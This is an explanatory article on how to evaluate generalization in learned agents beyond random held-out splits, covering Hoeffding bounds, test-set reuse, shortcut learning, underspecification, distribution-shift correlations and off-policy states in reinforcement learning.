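# How to evaluate generalization in learned agents beyond held-out random splits

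## What a held-out random split measures

A learned agent is a system that chooses actions based on training rather than rules written by a programmer. Examples include a network that plays a video game, the controller of a warehouse robot, and a language model that uses software tools. To estimate how an agent will perform on new cases, developers usually divide a pool of cases randomly into two parts, train the agent on one, and score it on the other, held-out part. This division is called a random split, and researchers commonly treat the resulting score as a measure of how well the agent generalizes.

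Testing on held-out data from a random split is an old and nearly universal practice. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace its rise to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began to judge projects by their scores on unseen data. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, reviewed 195 conference papers on language processing and computer vision that evaluated a model. Of these, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, 53 used data from a different one (some did both), and only 26 gave error bars. Researchers working on game-playing agents adopted the practice late. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that it was still customary to train and test on the same environments.

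### An agent in a maze

One agent that Cobbe and colleagues trained is simple enough to introduce the vocabulary. It moves through square mazes with side lengths from 3 to 25. Kruskal's algorithm lays out the corridors by joining cells without closing a loop. The agent observes only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it, where each cell holds a wall, empty space, the goal or the agent itself. An episode is one attempt at one maze, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 500 time steps.

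The agent's policy maps its observations, and anything it has stored from earlier steps, to actions. Reward is the number that training is meant to increase. In reinforcement learning, the training program runs many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions that tend to bring reward become more likely. For simplicity, an episode here scores 1 if the agent reaches the goal in time and 0 otherwise.

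The training distribution, D, determines how probable each maze is. For example, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each cell of an 8-by-8 grid is a wall with probability 0.2. The generator discards any maze with unreachable squares and places the agent and goal on random vacant cells. The range of conditions D covers, such as maze sizes, layouts and goal positions, is the training regime. Cases drawn from D are in-distribution.

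An evaluator who has the generator can draw as many fresh test mazes from D as the budget allows. For a fixed collection, a random split serves much the same purpose, since two random parts of one pool differ only by chance. Current work follows this pattern. For example, *SERA* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning methods, trained a small maze-solving model on 7,424 mazes and tested it on 400 others, all 17 by 17.

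Evaluators hold cases back to detect memorization. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) explains that a flexible enough system can store its training data and reproduce it on request, so a score on those data is no evidence of success on anything else. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and compared their scores on training levels and new ones. The gap was substantial below 4,000 training levels and still visible at 16,000. A random split exposes this failure with little effort, an advantage that criticism of the method should acknowledge.

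### The guarantee

Freeze the policy and call it π. Let s(π, m) be its score on maze m, somewhere between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is the expected performance on D, the average score over endlessly many mazes from the recipe:

R(π) = E[s(π, m)], with m drawn from D.

Nobody can observe R(π) directly. An evaluator can observe the test average over n mazes:

R̂(π) = (1/n) · [s(π, m₁) + … + s(π, mₙ)].

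If the n test mazes are independent draws from D and played no part in training or selecting π, then R̂ is an unbiased estimate of R, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off it is likely to be:

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence with 1,000 scored episodes, each on its own maze, the right-hand side must equal 0.05, so exp(−2000ε²) = 0.025, which gives 2000ε² = ln 40 ≈ 3.69 and ε ≈ 0.043. If an agent solves 870 of the 1,000 mazes, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is therefore about 82.7% to 91.3%. Intervals computed this way contain the true value for at least 95% of test sets drawn the same way. Some textbooks, such as Dive into Deep Learning in *Generalization in Classification*, bound the error in only one direction, which gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points instead of 4.3 for the same 1,000 episodes.

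The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Small test sets give very imprecise estimates. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, gives an example with 18 test cases in which one random split yields 17 correct answers and another yields 14. The accuracies are 94% and 78%, and Hoeffding's margin at n = 18 is 32 points either way.

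The result is useful because it assumes so little. It doesn't depend on the size of the network, the training method or the number of training mazes, and it holds for a lookup table as well as a language model. However, it applies to one frozen policy, not to the training procedure that produced it. Retraining the same network from a different random start produces a different policy, and the old test score guarantees nothing about that one.

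### What breaks when a condition fails

The guarantee requires that the held-out examples be independent draws from D and that they played no part in training or selecting the agent. Either condition can fail unnoticed, and the formula will still return a margin.

A held-out score depends on how often each kind of case appears in the test distribution. Suppose the maze agent succeeds on 95% of mazes up to 20 cells wide and 50% of wider ones. If sides are spread evenly from 3 to 25, its expected success rate on D is about 85%, and its score on a large test set will be close to that. But a user whose mazes are all 21 to 25 cells wide gets 50%, even though all of those mazes lie inside the training regime. Differences too small to notice can also lower performance. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers imitated the original procedure to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, a standard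 collection of labelled photographs, models performed about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle shifts in how they had collected the images.

Test cases may not be independent. In the evaluation for *SERA*, the model produced 2,048 responses for each of the 400 test mazes. Those 819,200 responses measure its success on these 400 mazes very precisely. But the sample size for estimating its success on mazes in general is still 400, with a margin of error of 6.8 points, because more responses to the same maze provide no information about other mazes.

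Independence can also fail between the test cases and the training cases. If a pool stores every maze in four rotations as separate files, a random split that sends 80% of the files to training will leave more than 99% of the test files with at least one other rotation of the same maze in the training set. The score then measures success on rotated copies of familiar mazes. Splitting by maze instead of by file prevents this, and Gal likewise advises keeping strongly correlated data on the same side of the split. When nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data, this failure is called contamination.

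The condition that careful people break most often is that the test set must not be used to select the agent. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of its agent during training, each with a true success rate of exactly 80%, scores them all on the same 1,000 mazes and publishes the best. If the versions' failures are independent, the winner will score about 82.4% on average. The extra 2.4 points are due to luck, and its expected score on new mazes is still 80%. Hoeffding's inequality can be corrected for this selection. For T policies fixed in advance, its right-hand side grows to 2T · exp(−2nε²), a form that *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) uses. For 20 policies, the margin widens from 4.3 to 5.8 points.

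The correction no longer applies once developers design the next agent after seeing how the last one scored. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that this kind of repeated use can easily overfit the held-out set, making it less reliable as a test. Deciding when to stop training also counts as use, and *Model validation in machine learning* classes any data that inform that decision as development data, whatever they are called. Freezing each candidate before collecting a fresh sample to test it on avoids this problem. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adopts this method for agents that propose changes to themselves.

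### Three claims under one word

Suppose every condition holds and the agent scores 99%. People will say that it generalizes, and they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the agent succeeds on new cases of the same kind, solving about as many new mazes from D as before. They may mean that it succeeds under changed conditions, where the mazes are bigger, contain loops, or look different. (*Understanding Goal Generalisation* includes such tests, with a green goal object and two shapes that never occur in training.) Or they may mean that the agent has learned the rule its designers intended. For an agent that sees only a small patch of the maze at a time, that rule might be to explore systematically and remember which corridors it has already tried.

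It is easy to confuse one meaning of generalization with another. *HRM-Agent* (2025) trained an agent in randomly generated mazes with doors that open and close. The paper argues that because there are so many possible mazes, the agent is less likely to have learned the best path through each one and more likely to have learned a general way of producing paths. This is a sound argument against memorization, but it doesn't establish which general way the agent learned.

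Some of the three claims can hold while others fail, as with a policy that keeps a wall on its right-hand side. Kruskal's algorithm never closes a loop, so given enough time steps this policy reaches the goal in every maze from D and gets a perfect test score. It also passes one test under changed conditions, since it solves loop-free mazes of any size if the time limit grows with them. But if someone removes a few walls so that the goal stands beside a free-standing block in the middle, the agent, which never had the intended rule, follows the outer wall until time runs out. Conversely, an agent might search systematically and still walk past a green goal because nothing in training taught its visual layers to detect green.

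Hoeffding's bound applies only to success on new mazes from D, because both R and R̂ are average scores on mazes from D. Two policies that score alike on those mazes get the same interval, even if they behave differently elsewhere. A shortcut (a solution that agrees with the intended rule on nearly all training-like cases) therefore gets the same interval as the rule. If a fraction δ of future mazes comes from another source, a true success rate of R on D guarantees only that the overall rate lies between (1 − δ)R and (1 − δ)R + δ. For R = 0.87 and δ = 0.1, that range is 78% to 88%, which may be good enough. If all the mazes come from the other source, the range is 0 to 100%.

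*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes generalization in this technical sense as doing well on more data from the same source, and expressly not on data from other sources. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly argue that, under the conditions above, a benchmark score supports an inference about expected error on the benchmark's own distribution, but that a claim about related problems or the task in general needs further conditions, with their own evidence. The bound also doesn't explain why an agent succeeds on new cases. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) objects that it amounts to saying the learner does well on unseen data because it does well on held-out data.

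In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents on computer-generated levels. In some games, the agents coped with new levels from the same generator. The results suggested that success on human-designed levels depended heavily on the generator's design, which a split of the generated levels could not have revealed.

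The stronger claims need other evidence, which comes mainly from three methods. In an out-of-regime test, evaluators score the agent on cases that fall outside the training regime in a stated respect but for which the intended rule still determines the right answer. In competency-based evaluation, they use performance on many tasks to infer an underlying ability that should explain and predict success on further tasks. In structural analysis, researchers look inside the trained network for the computation that produces the behaviour.

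## Why a high held-out score does not identify the learned rule

In mazes without loops, the wall-following agent and one that explores systematically can both score 100% on a random test set, and the score gives no hint which rule either agent follows. The general argument runs like this:

1. Several different rules fit the same training cases.
2. Some of these rules also agree on nearly all other cases from the training distribution D.
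3. A random test set contains only cases from D, so rules that agree on nearly all of D get nearly the same score.
4. The same rules can give different answers on cases that are rare or absent in D, and a change of conditions can make those cases common.

A high held-out score is useful because it excludes every rule that does badly on D, but the remaining rules may still behave very differently from one another outside D.

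Suppose a revised generator places the goal beside a free-standing block in 1% of mazes. The wall-follower fails on exactly those mazes, so its expected score on D is 99%, but it drops to 50% for a user who meets this layout in half of all mazes. A systematic explorer that runs out of time in a random 1% of mazes, whatever their layout, has an expected score of 99% both on D and for the user. A larger test set drawn from D would not separate the two agents, because their expected scores on D are the same.

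Inspecting an agent's failures may help identify the rule it learned. Each agent will fail about ten times in 1,000 test mazes, and an evaluator may notice that all ten mazes the wall-follower fails contain a free-standing block. This check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it depends on somebody knowing what to look for, and ten cases are very few, since Hoeffding's margin at n = 10 is 43 points. If the two rules differ in only one maze in a thousand, a test set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such maze.

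*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports this problem in a comparison of methods for correcting image classifiers. The study selected models by their average accuracy across groups of images, and in every dataset but one the minority groups contained two samples. A classifier that guesses between two classes gets both right a quarter of the time. Validation scores significantly overestimated performance on the final test data, and for some datasets, relying on them also led to choosing the wrong training settings.

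### Shortcut learning and underspecification

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but all three rules work on those too, so the high score did not identify which rule it had learned. When the researchers placed the objects elsewhere, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to sort by location.

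Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location. People expect the rule to be about shape because of what they already know about stars and moons. The architecture can also change which rule a network learns, even when the training data and held-out score stay the same. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own connections. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

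The paper also collects less artificial cases. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. In an older case, which the paper cites as a personal communication, rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour but were actually smelling the paint.

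Geirhos and colleagues argued that larger datasets don't remove such opportunities, because systematic biases persist in large collections. Later work on bigger models gives some support. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on image sets with a growing share of spurious correlations (cues that usually accompany an answer without determining it). Both models improved on types of spurious correlation that the fine-tuning had not included, but got worse on images without one. They had plausibly been relying on such cues for part of their ordinary accuracy.

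*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. If those predictors behave differently on other data, arbitrary choices made during training determine which behaviour the user gets.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days L that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/L, so early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.6 with L = 2 and β = 0.2 with L = 10 both give growth of 0.1 per day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But the standard equations predict that about 1.5% of the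 population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 15% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of L at which the fitting program happened to start.

They found the same thing in real data. Many genetic variants occur together in clusters, so a predictor can use one variant in place of another from the same cluster with little effect on its accuracy. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different variants from each cluster, and trained them on a mostly British group of people. The predictors performed about equally well on held-out British data but varied far more on people outside that group. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so for people outside the group, choosing the predictor that did best on British data was only slightly better than choosing at random.

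D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older explanation of shortcuts, in which the shortcut is the best available rule on D. For example, doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so a classifier that uses the ink can outscore one that uses only the skin. Every network trained on those pictures should show much the same defect. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a network that learned the intended rule would score just as well, but training does not favor it over the shortcut.

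This suggests a practical check, which D'Amour and colleagues carried out on image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They retrained each network several times with small changes such as a different random seed, confirmed that the held-out scores stayed nearly equal, and then compared the copies on tests designed for the application. They found evidence of underspecification in all four areas. Finding no differences between the copies would be weaker evidence, because a few retrained copies cover only a small part of the possible solutions, and all of them may have learned to use the ink.

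### Learning to add

Addition makes the argument easy to check because everyone agrees on the intended rule and a researcher can write out every case. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) used all 10,000 ordered pairs of integers from 0 to 99, written as strings such as 49+07=056.

One of the learners is a lookup table. Each entry maps two digits and an incoming carry to the digit to write and the carry to pass on. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible entries, and the table contains those that occur in its training sums. On a random split with 80% of the sums for training, the table answers every held-out sum correctly. This was almost certain, because the table lacks an entry only if every sum that uses it is held out. For any given entry, the probability of that is less than one in 10³¹, since each occurs in at least 45 of the 10,000 sums. When Shintani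 instead held back sums in which carrying continues from one column to the next, every held-out sum needed an entry the table lacked, so it scored 0%.

Applying a complete table column by column is ordinary school addition, so it would be unfair to call the table's rule wrong. But the random split does not show how much the learner depends on having seen every combination. Shintani also tested a table that applies the order rule, so an entry for 3 + 8 also covers 8 + 3. Both tables score 100% on the random split. On a split that holds out certain pairs of units digits, the table with the order rule scores 85% and the plain table scores 0%.

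Shintani then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with one layer and a width of 16. The model trained on all 10,000 sums, so its 92.0% on two-digit sums is not a held-out score. When the same sums appeared in a three-digit layout, as in 049+007=0056, it got 0.08% right, even though the layout introduced no new digit combinations.

Adding three-digit versions of the same sums to the training data raised the layout score to 44%, although accuracy in the original format fell to 59%. These models still got almost no real three-digit sums right. Shintani traced the errors to a shortcut, in which the network behaved as if it had learned to write the carry in the hundreds place instead of adding the hundreds column. When two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 otherwise. The two rules therefore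 give the same answer on every training sum, and no random split of those sums could have distinguished them.

Extra examples aimed at this error reversed the network's bias toward the carry digit, while the same number of extra familiar examples did not. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the share of answers with the top two digits right rose from 0.02% to 69%. But only 3% of whole answers were right, because the network now put wrong lower digits after correct upper ones. Adding examples that trained the lower digits together with the correct upper digits raised whole-answer accuracy on these sums to 54%, compared with 31% for a control with the same number of extra examples. In a slightly larger network, when the upper digits were right, nearly all the remaining errors were in the tens digit. Training aimed at those errors raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

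These failures may not occur in the same order in other systems. The networks have one or two layers, and Shintani did not vary their size systematically or reconstruct the internal computation behind the carry error. String length may partly explain the layout result, because the three-digit strings are longer than any in the original training data and the network never learned to use the later positions. Length is unlikely to be the full explanation, because versions that represented position in other ways also failed. The carry error is clearer evidence because the wrong rule is known, it agreed perfectly with the right rule in training, and the repair worked because of its content.

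Shintani's harder splits divide the pool by a property of the cases instead of by chance. In *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested such splits on human language, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. They found that random splits overestimated performance, and that even splits designed to be as biased as possible often underestimated the error on newly collected text from the same domain. No split of a single pool can test cases that the pool doesn't contain. They recommend using several independently collected test sets or, where that isn't feasible, several biased splits.

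Held-out scores are too high partly because training and test data overlap. *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation* (Babl, Hennen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three systems that mark names of people, places and organizations in text. On five standard benchmarks, the systems scored 2% to 10% higher on names that also occurred in the training data than on new ones (measured by F1, which combines missed names and false alarms). The researchers propose a splitting method that keeps almost every name on one side only. The resulting test better measures performance on new names, but a system could still pass it by relying on capital letters.

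### Training on the test set

For language models trained by reinforcement learning, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tried to measure how little a held-out set reveals. Their idea was to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another directly on its test problems, and then score both on the test problems. If P is the share of test problems that a model solves at the first attempt, the Oracle Performance Gap is

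OPG = [P(trained on test set) − P(trained on training set)] / P(trained on test set).

They expected a large gap if the test problems contained something that a model could not pick up from the training problems. The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote five solutions to each problem and training reinforced those with the right final answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce given solutions. The results for the larger model, in percent, were:

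| Benchmark | Untuned | RL, training set | RL, test set | OPG (RL) | OPG (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 | 34.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 | 4.66 |
| DeepScaler (mixed mathematics) | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 | 36.04 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 | 32.01 |

With reinforcement learning, access to the test problems made almost no difference. The difference also stayed small with another training algorithm, with a Llama model and on three other reasoning benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that evaluators can no longer learn much about generalization from whether a model has seen the test problems, and that existing datasets are probably redundant.

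A zero gap between the test scores of a model trained on the training set and one trained on the test set does not rule out real generalization, because a model that had fully mastered the intended rule would score the same whichever problems it had trained on. The model may also have had the skill before training. On MATH, the untuned model already solved 68.80% of the problems, and reinforcement learning on a tenth of the training problems raised this to 73.64%, achieving more than nine-tenths of the gain from the full set. Training seems to have mostly made the model better at using what it could already do. The model trained on the test set still failed 26% of the problems it had trained on, so this kind of training evidently does not store answers well, and that model's score is not much of an upper limit.

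The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is also weaker than the table suggests. On MATH, the supervised model trained on the test set scored 64.20%, worse than the untuned model. The same happened on GSM8K, and on HeadQA the paper reports the same score for both. A large gap between two models damaged by fine-tuning is a poor standard for what a sound benchmark should show.

The paper's tests under other conditions are more informative. To test the effect of difficulty, Chen and colleagues had a language model sort mathematics problems into five levels and trained a separate model on each level. The five 7-billion-parameter models had similar averages across all levels, between 78.6% and 80.1%. On the hardest problems, the model trained on that level scored 64% and the model trained on the easiest level scored 52%, but the first model had been trained on those same problems. On a separate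 balanced test set, the two scored 52.5% and 50%, and the untuned model also scored 50%. The 3-billion-parameter models differed clearly on the separate set, with 47.5% against 32.5%, but Chen and colleagues had chosen which saved version of each model to use by its accuracy on that set.

The distance test used models trained on 2,000 problems with similar wording and content, then tested them on five groups of problems increasingly far from the training set, as measured by a text-embedding model. The larger model gained 7.25 points over its untuned version on the nearest group, gained 6.5, 5 and 1.25 on the next three, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. Each group had only 80 problems, so the 2.5-point loss is two problems, too few to call a reversal. The steady decline across the five groups, which also appears in the smaller model, is better evidence that the benefit of narrow training fades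 with distance, unless the distant problems also differ in some other way, such as difficulty.

The counterfactual test changed a rule inside each problem, for example by redefining the order of operations or defining speed as time divided by distance. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so faulty problems explain only a little of the drop. Chen and colleagues infer that the models recite memorized rules instead of reasoning, and the example failures in the paper fit that explanation. But the larger model applied the invented rule correctly in 41% of the problems, which pure recitation cannot explain. The paper also gives no score for the untuned model on this test, so it is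 unclear whether reinforcement learning increased recitation, reduced it or had no effect.

So the near-zero gap is hard to interpret, but the drop under altered rules shows something the ordinary test set did not. The exact effect sizes are too uncertain to rely on heavily, because there were few models and the groups were small.

### Accuracy on the line

Rules with equal held-out scores can behave differently under changed conditions, but the argument so far doesn't establish how often they do. If models with higher held-out scores usually also performed better under changed conditions, the held-out score would be a good practical guide even though it doesn't identify the rule.

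Strong evidence for this comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on held-out data from D with its accuracy on data from another source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale of standard deviations, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1, the models often lay close to a straight line. If the line had a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on D would score about 78% on the other data, and a model with 95% would score about 87%.

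On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, where models do clearly worse than on the original, the original score accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the new scores among 219 models. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Neural networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line relating the two scores, and changing the amount of data or the length of training moved a model along that line. Of two image classifiers under a shift of this sort, the one with the better held-out score was almost always the better choice.

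Evaluators can find the line for a new shift only by testing a number of models on shifted data, so the correlation can spare later models an out-of-regime test but can't replace such testing altogether. A tight line also doesn't rule out a shared shortcut, because models that all rely on the same cue to a similar degree will lose accuracy together. Finally, the studies concern models that classify or measure single inputs, mostly images, and an agent that acts over many steps can fail in other ways.

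Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. In one dataset, the task is to find tumour tissue on microscope slides, and the shifted data come from a hospital that contributed no training slides. Models with 95% accuracy on D ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. The variation remained after the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) describes such a pattern, where models all score high on D but vary widely on shifted data, as underspecification. It also found datasets where the models with the best scores on D were not the best on the shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a negative correlation between accuracy on D and accuracy on shifted data in two image datasets by combining noisy training data with many features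 irrelevant to the task.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a change of data exposes a model's reliance on a spurious cue, and showed that the correlation disappears when those conditions hold. Roughly, the cue has to help on D and hurt on the new data. For example, photographs of cows from another country do not reveal that a classifier relies on grass if those cows also stand on grass. Most of the leading benchmarks the researchers audited still showed the correlation, which suggests that their shifts leave the relevant cues in place. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen describes a tendency in the field to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

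A defender of the correlation can object that this explanation is circular, because if a benchmark counts as good only when the correlation fails on it, no good benchmark can support the correlation. The disagreement then depends on which changes an agent will meet in use. If those changes mostly preserve the cues the agent relies on, the benchmarks that show the correlation are representative and the held-out score is a fair guide. The tumour slides show that some real changes do not preserve those cues, and an evaluator can't tell from the held-out score which kind the agent will meet.

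An average over shifted data can also hide the failure. Suppose model A beats model B on D, and the new data contain 700 ordinary cases and 300 unusual ones. A solves 85% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the unusual ones, while B solves 70% and 55%. A scores higher overall, 71.5% to 65.5%, even though it does worse on the unusual cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then used a program to search for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on D tended to have lower accuracy.

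In chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of it. One smaller subset of these X-rays had an unusual share of patients with certain lung-lining conditions, which suggests the selection was not arbitrary. In wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset containing about 16% of it, which included more partly hidden animals and infrared pictures.

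A program that searches tens of thousands of images for a subset with a negative correlation will probably find one, so the researchers chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation on another. The negative correlation in the X-rays persisted when the two sets of models had different architectures, though its strength changed. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the selected subsets are not simply the hardest cases. In one dataset of drawings and photographs, however, the search found only a small subset with a weak negative correlation. Vision-language models not trained for these tasks kept a positive correlation, between 0.62 and 1.00, on all the image subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, since the two datasets were either both out-of-distribution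 for those models or both already in their training data.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) reached a similar result by comparing methods that predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. The methods failed when the new data consisted of groups defined by a strong spurious correlation. When the images were instead grouped by category, without such a correlation, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79.

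## How agents complicate the held-out set

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's answer to one test picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Once an agent turns left at a junction in a maze, everything it sees afterwards depends on that turn. Similarly, when a language model edits a program, its edits affect the error messages it reads next. Hoeffding's bound still applies to whole episodes, because freshly drawn mazes are independent whatever the agent does in them, but it gives no guarantee about situations that the agent's policy avoids.

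In reinforcement learning, the policy also shapes the training data, because the agent collects its own experience. An agent that finds a decent route early will mostly train on states along that route. (A state is the complete situation at one time step, such as the maze layout plus the agent's position.) If it then picks the right action in 99% of those states, and every mistake takes it off the route, it has a 63% chance of leaving the route within 100 steps. It then has to act in states it has hardly trained on, and a test set recorded along its usual route contains none of them.

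In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) tested two agents in a wide corridor, where a floor tile at the start indicates whether the reward is on the left or the right at the far end. Each agent sees only one tile around its body, so it has to retain this information as it walks. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both went to the correct end in more than 97% of runs. The agent without memory did this by walking along the wall on the correct side. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along, the agent with memory still reached the correct end in 99.6% of runs, while the agent without memory did so in 11% of runs with one cue and 0.4% with the other. The agent without memory almost never went to the wrong wall on its own, so ordinary test episodes would have given little sign of this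 weakness.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

One could imitate a random split by keeping part of an agent's recorded experience out of training. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that this tests only how well the network uses data it already has, and ignores whether the agent explored enough to find the important data. They propose to classify states by how an agent could come to be in them:

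- On-policy states are those the agent encounters, with a probability above some small α, when it follows its own policy from an allowed starting state.
- Off-policy states are those that some other policy would encounter with a probability above α, but the agent's own policy would not.
- Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no policy reaches from the start. "Valid" means that the rules of the game determine what happens next, so a screen of random pixels doesn't count.

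To say how well an agent does in a state, they compare three quantities. The value v_π(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy π, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The optimal value v\*(s) is the same quantity for the best possible policy. The estimate v̂(s) is the network's own prediction of v_π(s). The agents in the study were deep Q-networks, which learn such predictions for each available action and take the action with the highest one. Each definition has two conditions:

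|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β.

The first condition limits the prediction error, and the second limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible play. An agent has high repetition performance if both conditions hold in every on-policy state, high interpolation performance if they hold in every off-policy state, and high extrapolation performance if they hold in every unreachable state. The last two definitions replace v(s) with q(s, a), the expected reward after taking action a in state s, and require the conditions to hold for every action.

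An agent can meet one threshold and miss the other. Suppose the best policy would earn 100 points from some state, and the agent predicts 10 and earns 10. Its prediction is accurate, but it has played badly. In a state from which no agent can earn any points, every agent meets the performance threshold, but one that predicts 50 points misses the prediction threshold.

Witty and colleagues illustrate the categories with a grid in which the agent starts from a fixed cell and must move right at every step, either straight or diagonally. It can therefore never reach the upper left corner, although an agent placed there could still reach the goal. Suppose the agent is a lookup table with one entry for each cell and action. If it explores enough, it will visit every reachable cell and learn the correct values, so it will perform perfectly on repetition and interpolation. But it will have no information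 about the upper left corner. Few people would say that this agent generalizes, and extrapolation is the only one of the three definitions under which it doesn't.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) makes this point more generally. A policy that is optimal in all reachable states is guaranteed to succeed from any reachable starting point, so thorough exploration can replace generalization. This guarantee does not cover unreachable starting points. In a large game, no agent visits every state, so success in off-policy states is still some evidence of generalization. However, Witty and colleagues note that an outside evaluator may not know which of those states the agent visited in training.

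### One filled line in Amidar

Amidar is an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of lines, earns reward the first time it travels along each segment, and must avoid five enemies. The game always starts the same way, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable. Witty and colleagues wrote a version whose board they could change, and trained deep Q-networks on the default game until the reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

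The researchers produced off-policy states in three ways. They forced the agent to take 10 or 20 random actions after it had played for a while, handed it a game begun by a person, or handed it a game begun by a differently trained agent. The handover came after 100, 200 or up to 900 steps. For the human games, four people played 30 games each, and the researchers drew 75 long sequences from those games.

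The researchers created unreachable states by changing the game before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, filled in one to four segments as if the player had already traversed them, or changed the player's starting position.

In one example, filling a single segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left the player slightly less to do. Across the experiments, filled segments and new starting positions reduced performance the most. The agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without completing one segment. It also overestimated how well it would do in all the off-policy and unreachable states, whereas in the default game its errors were small and included both overestimates and underestimates.

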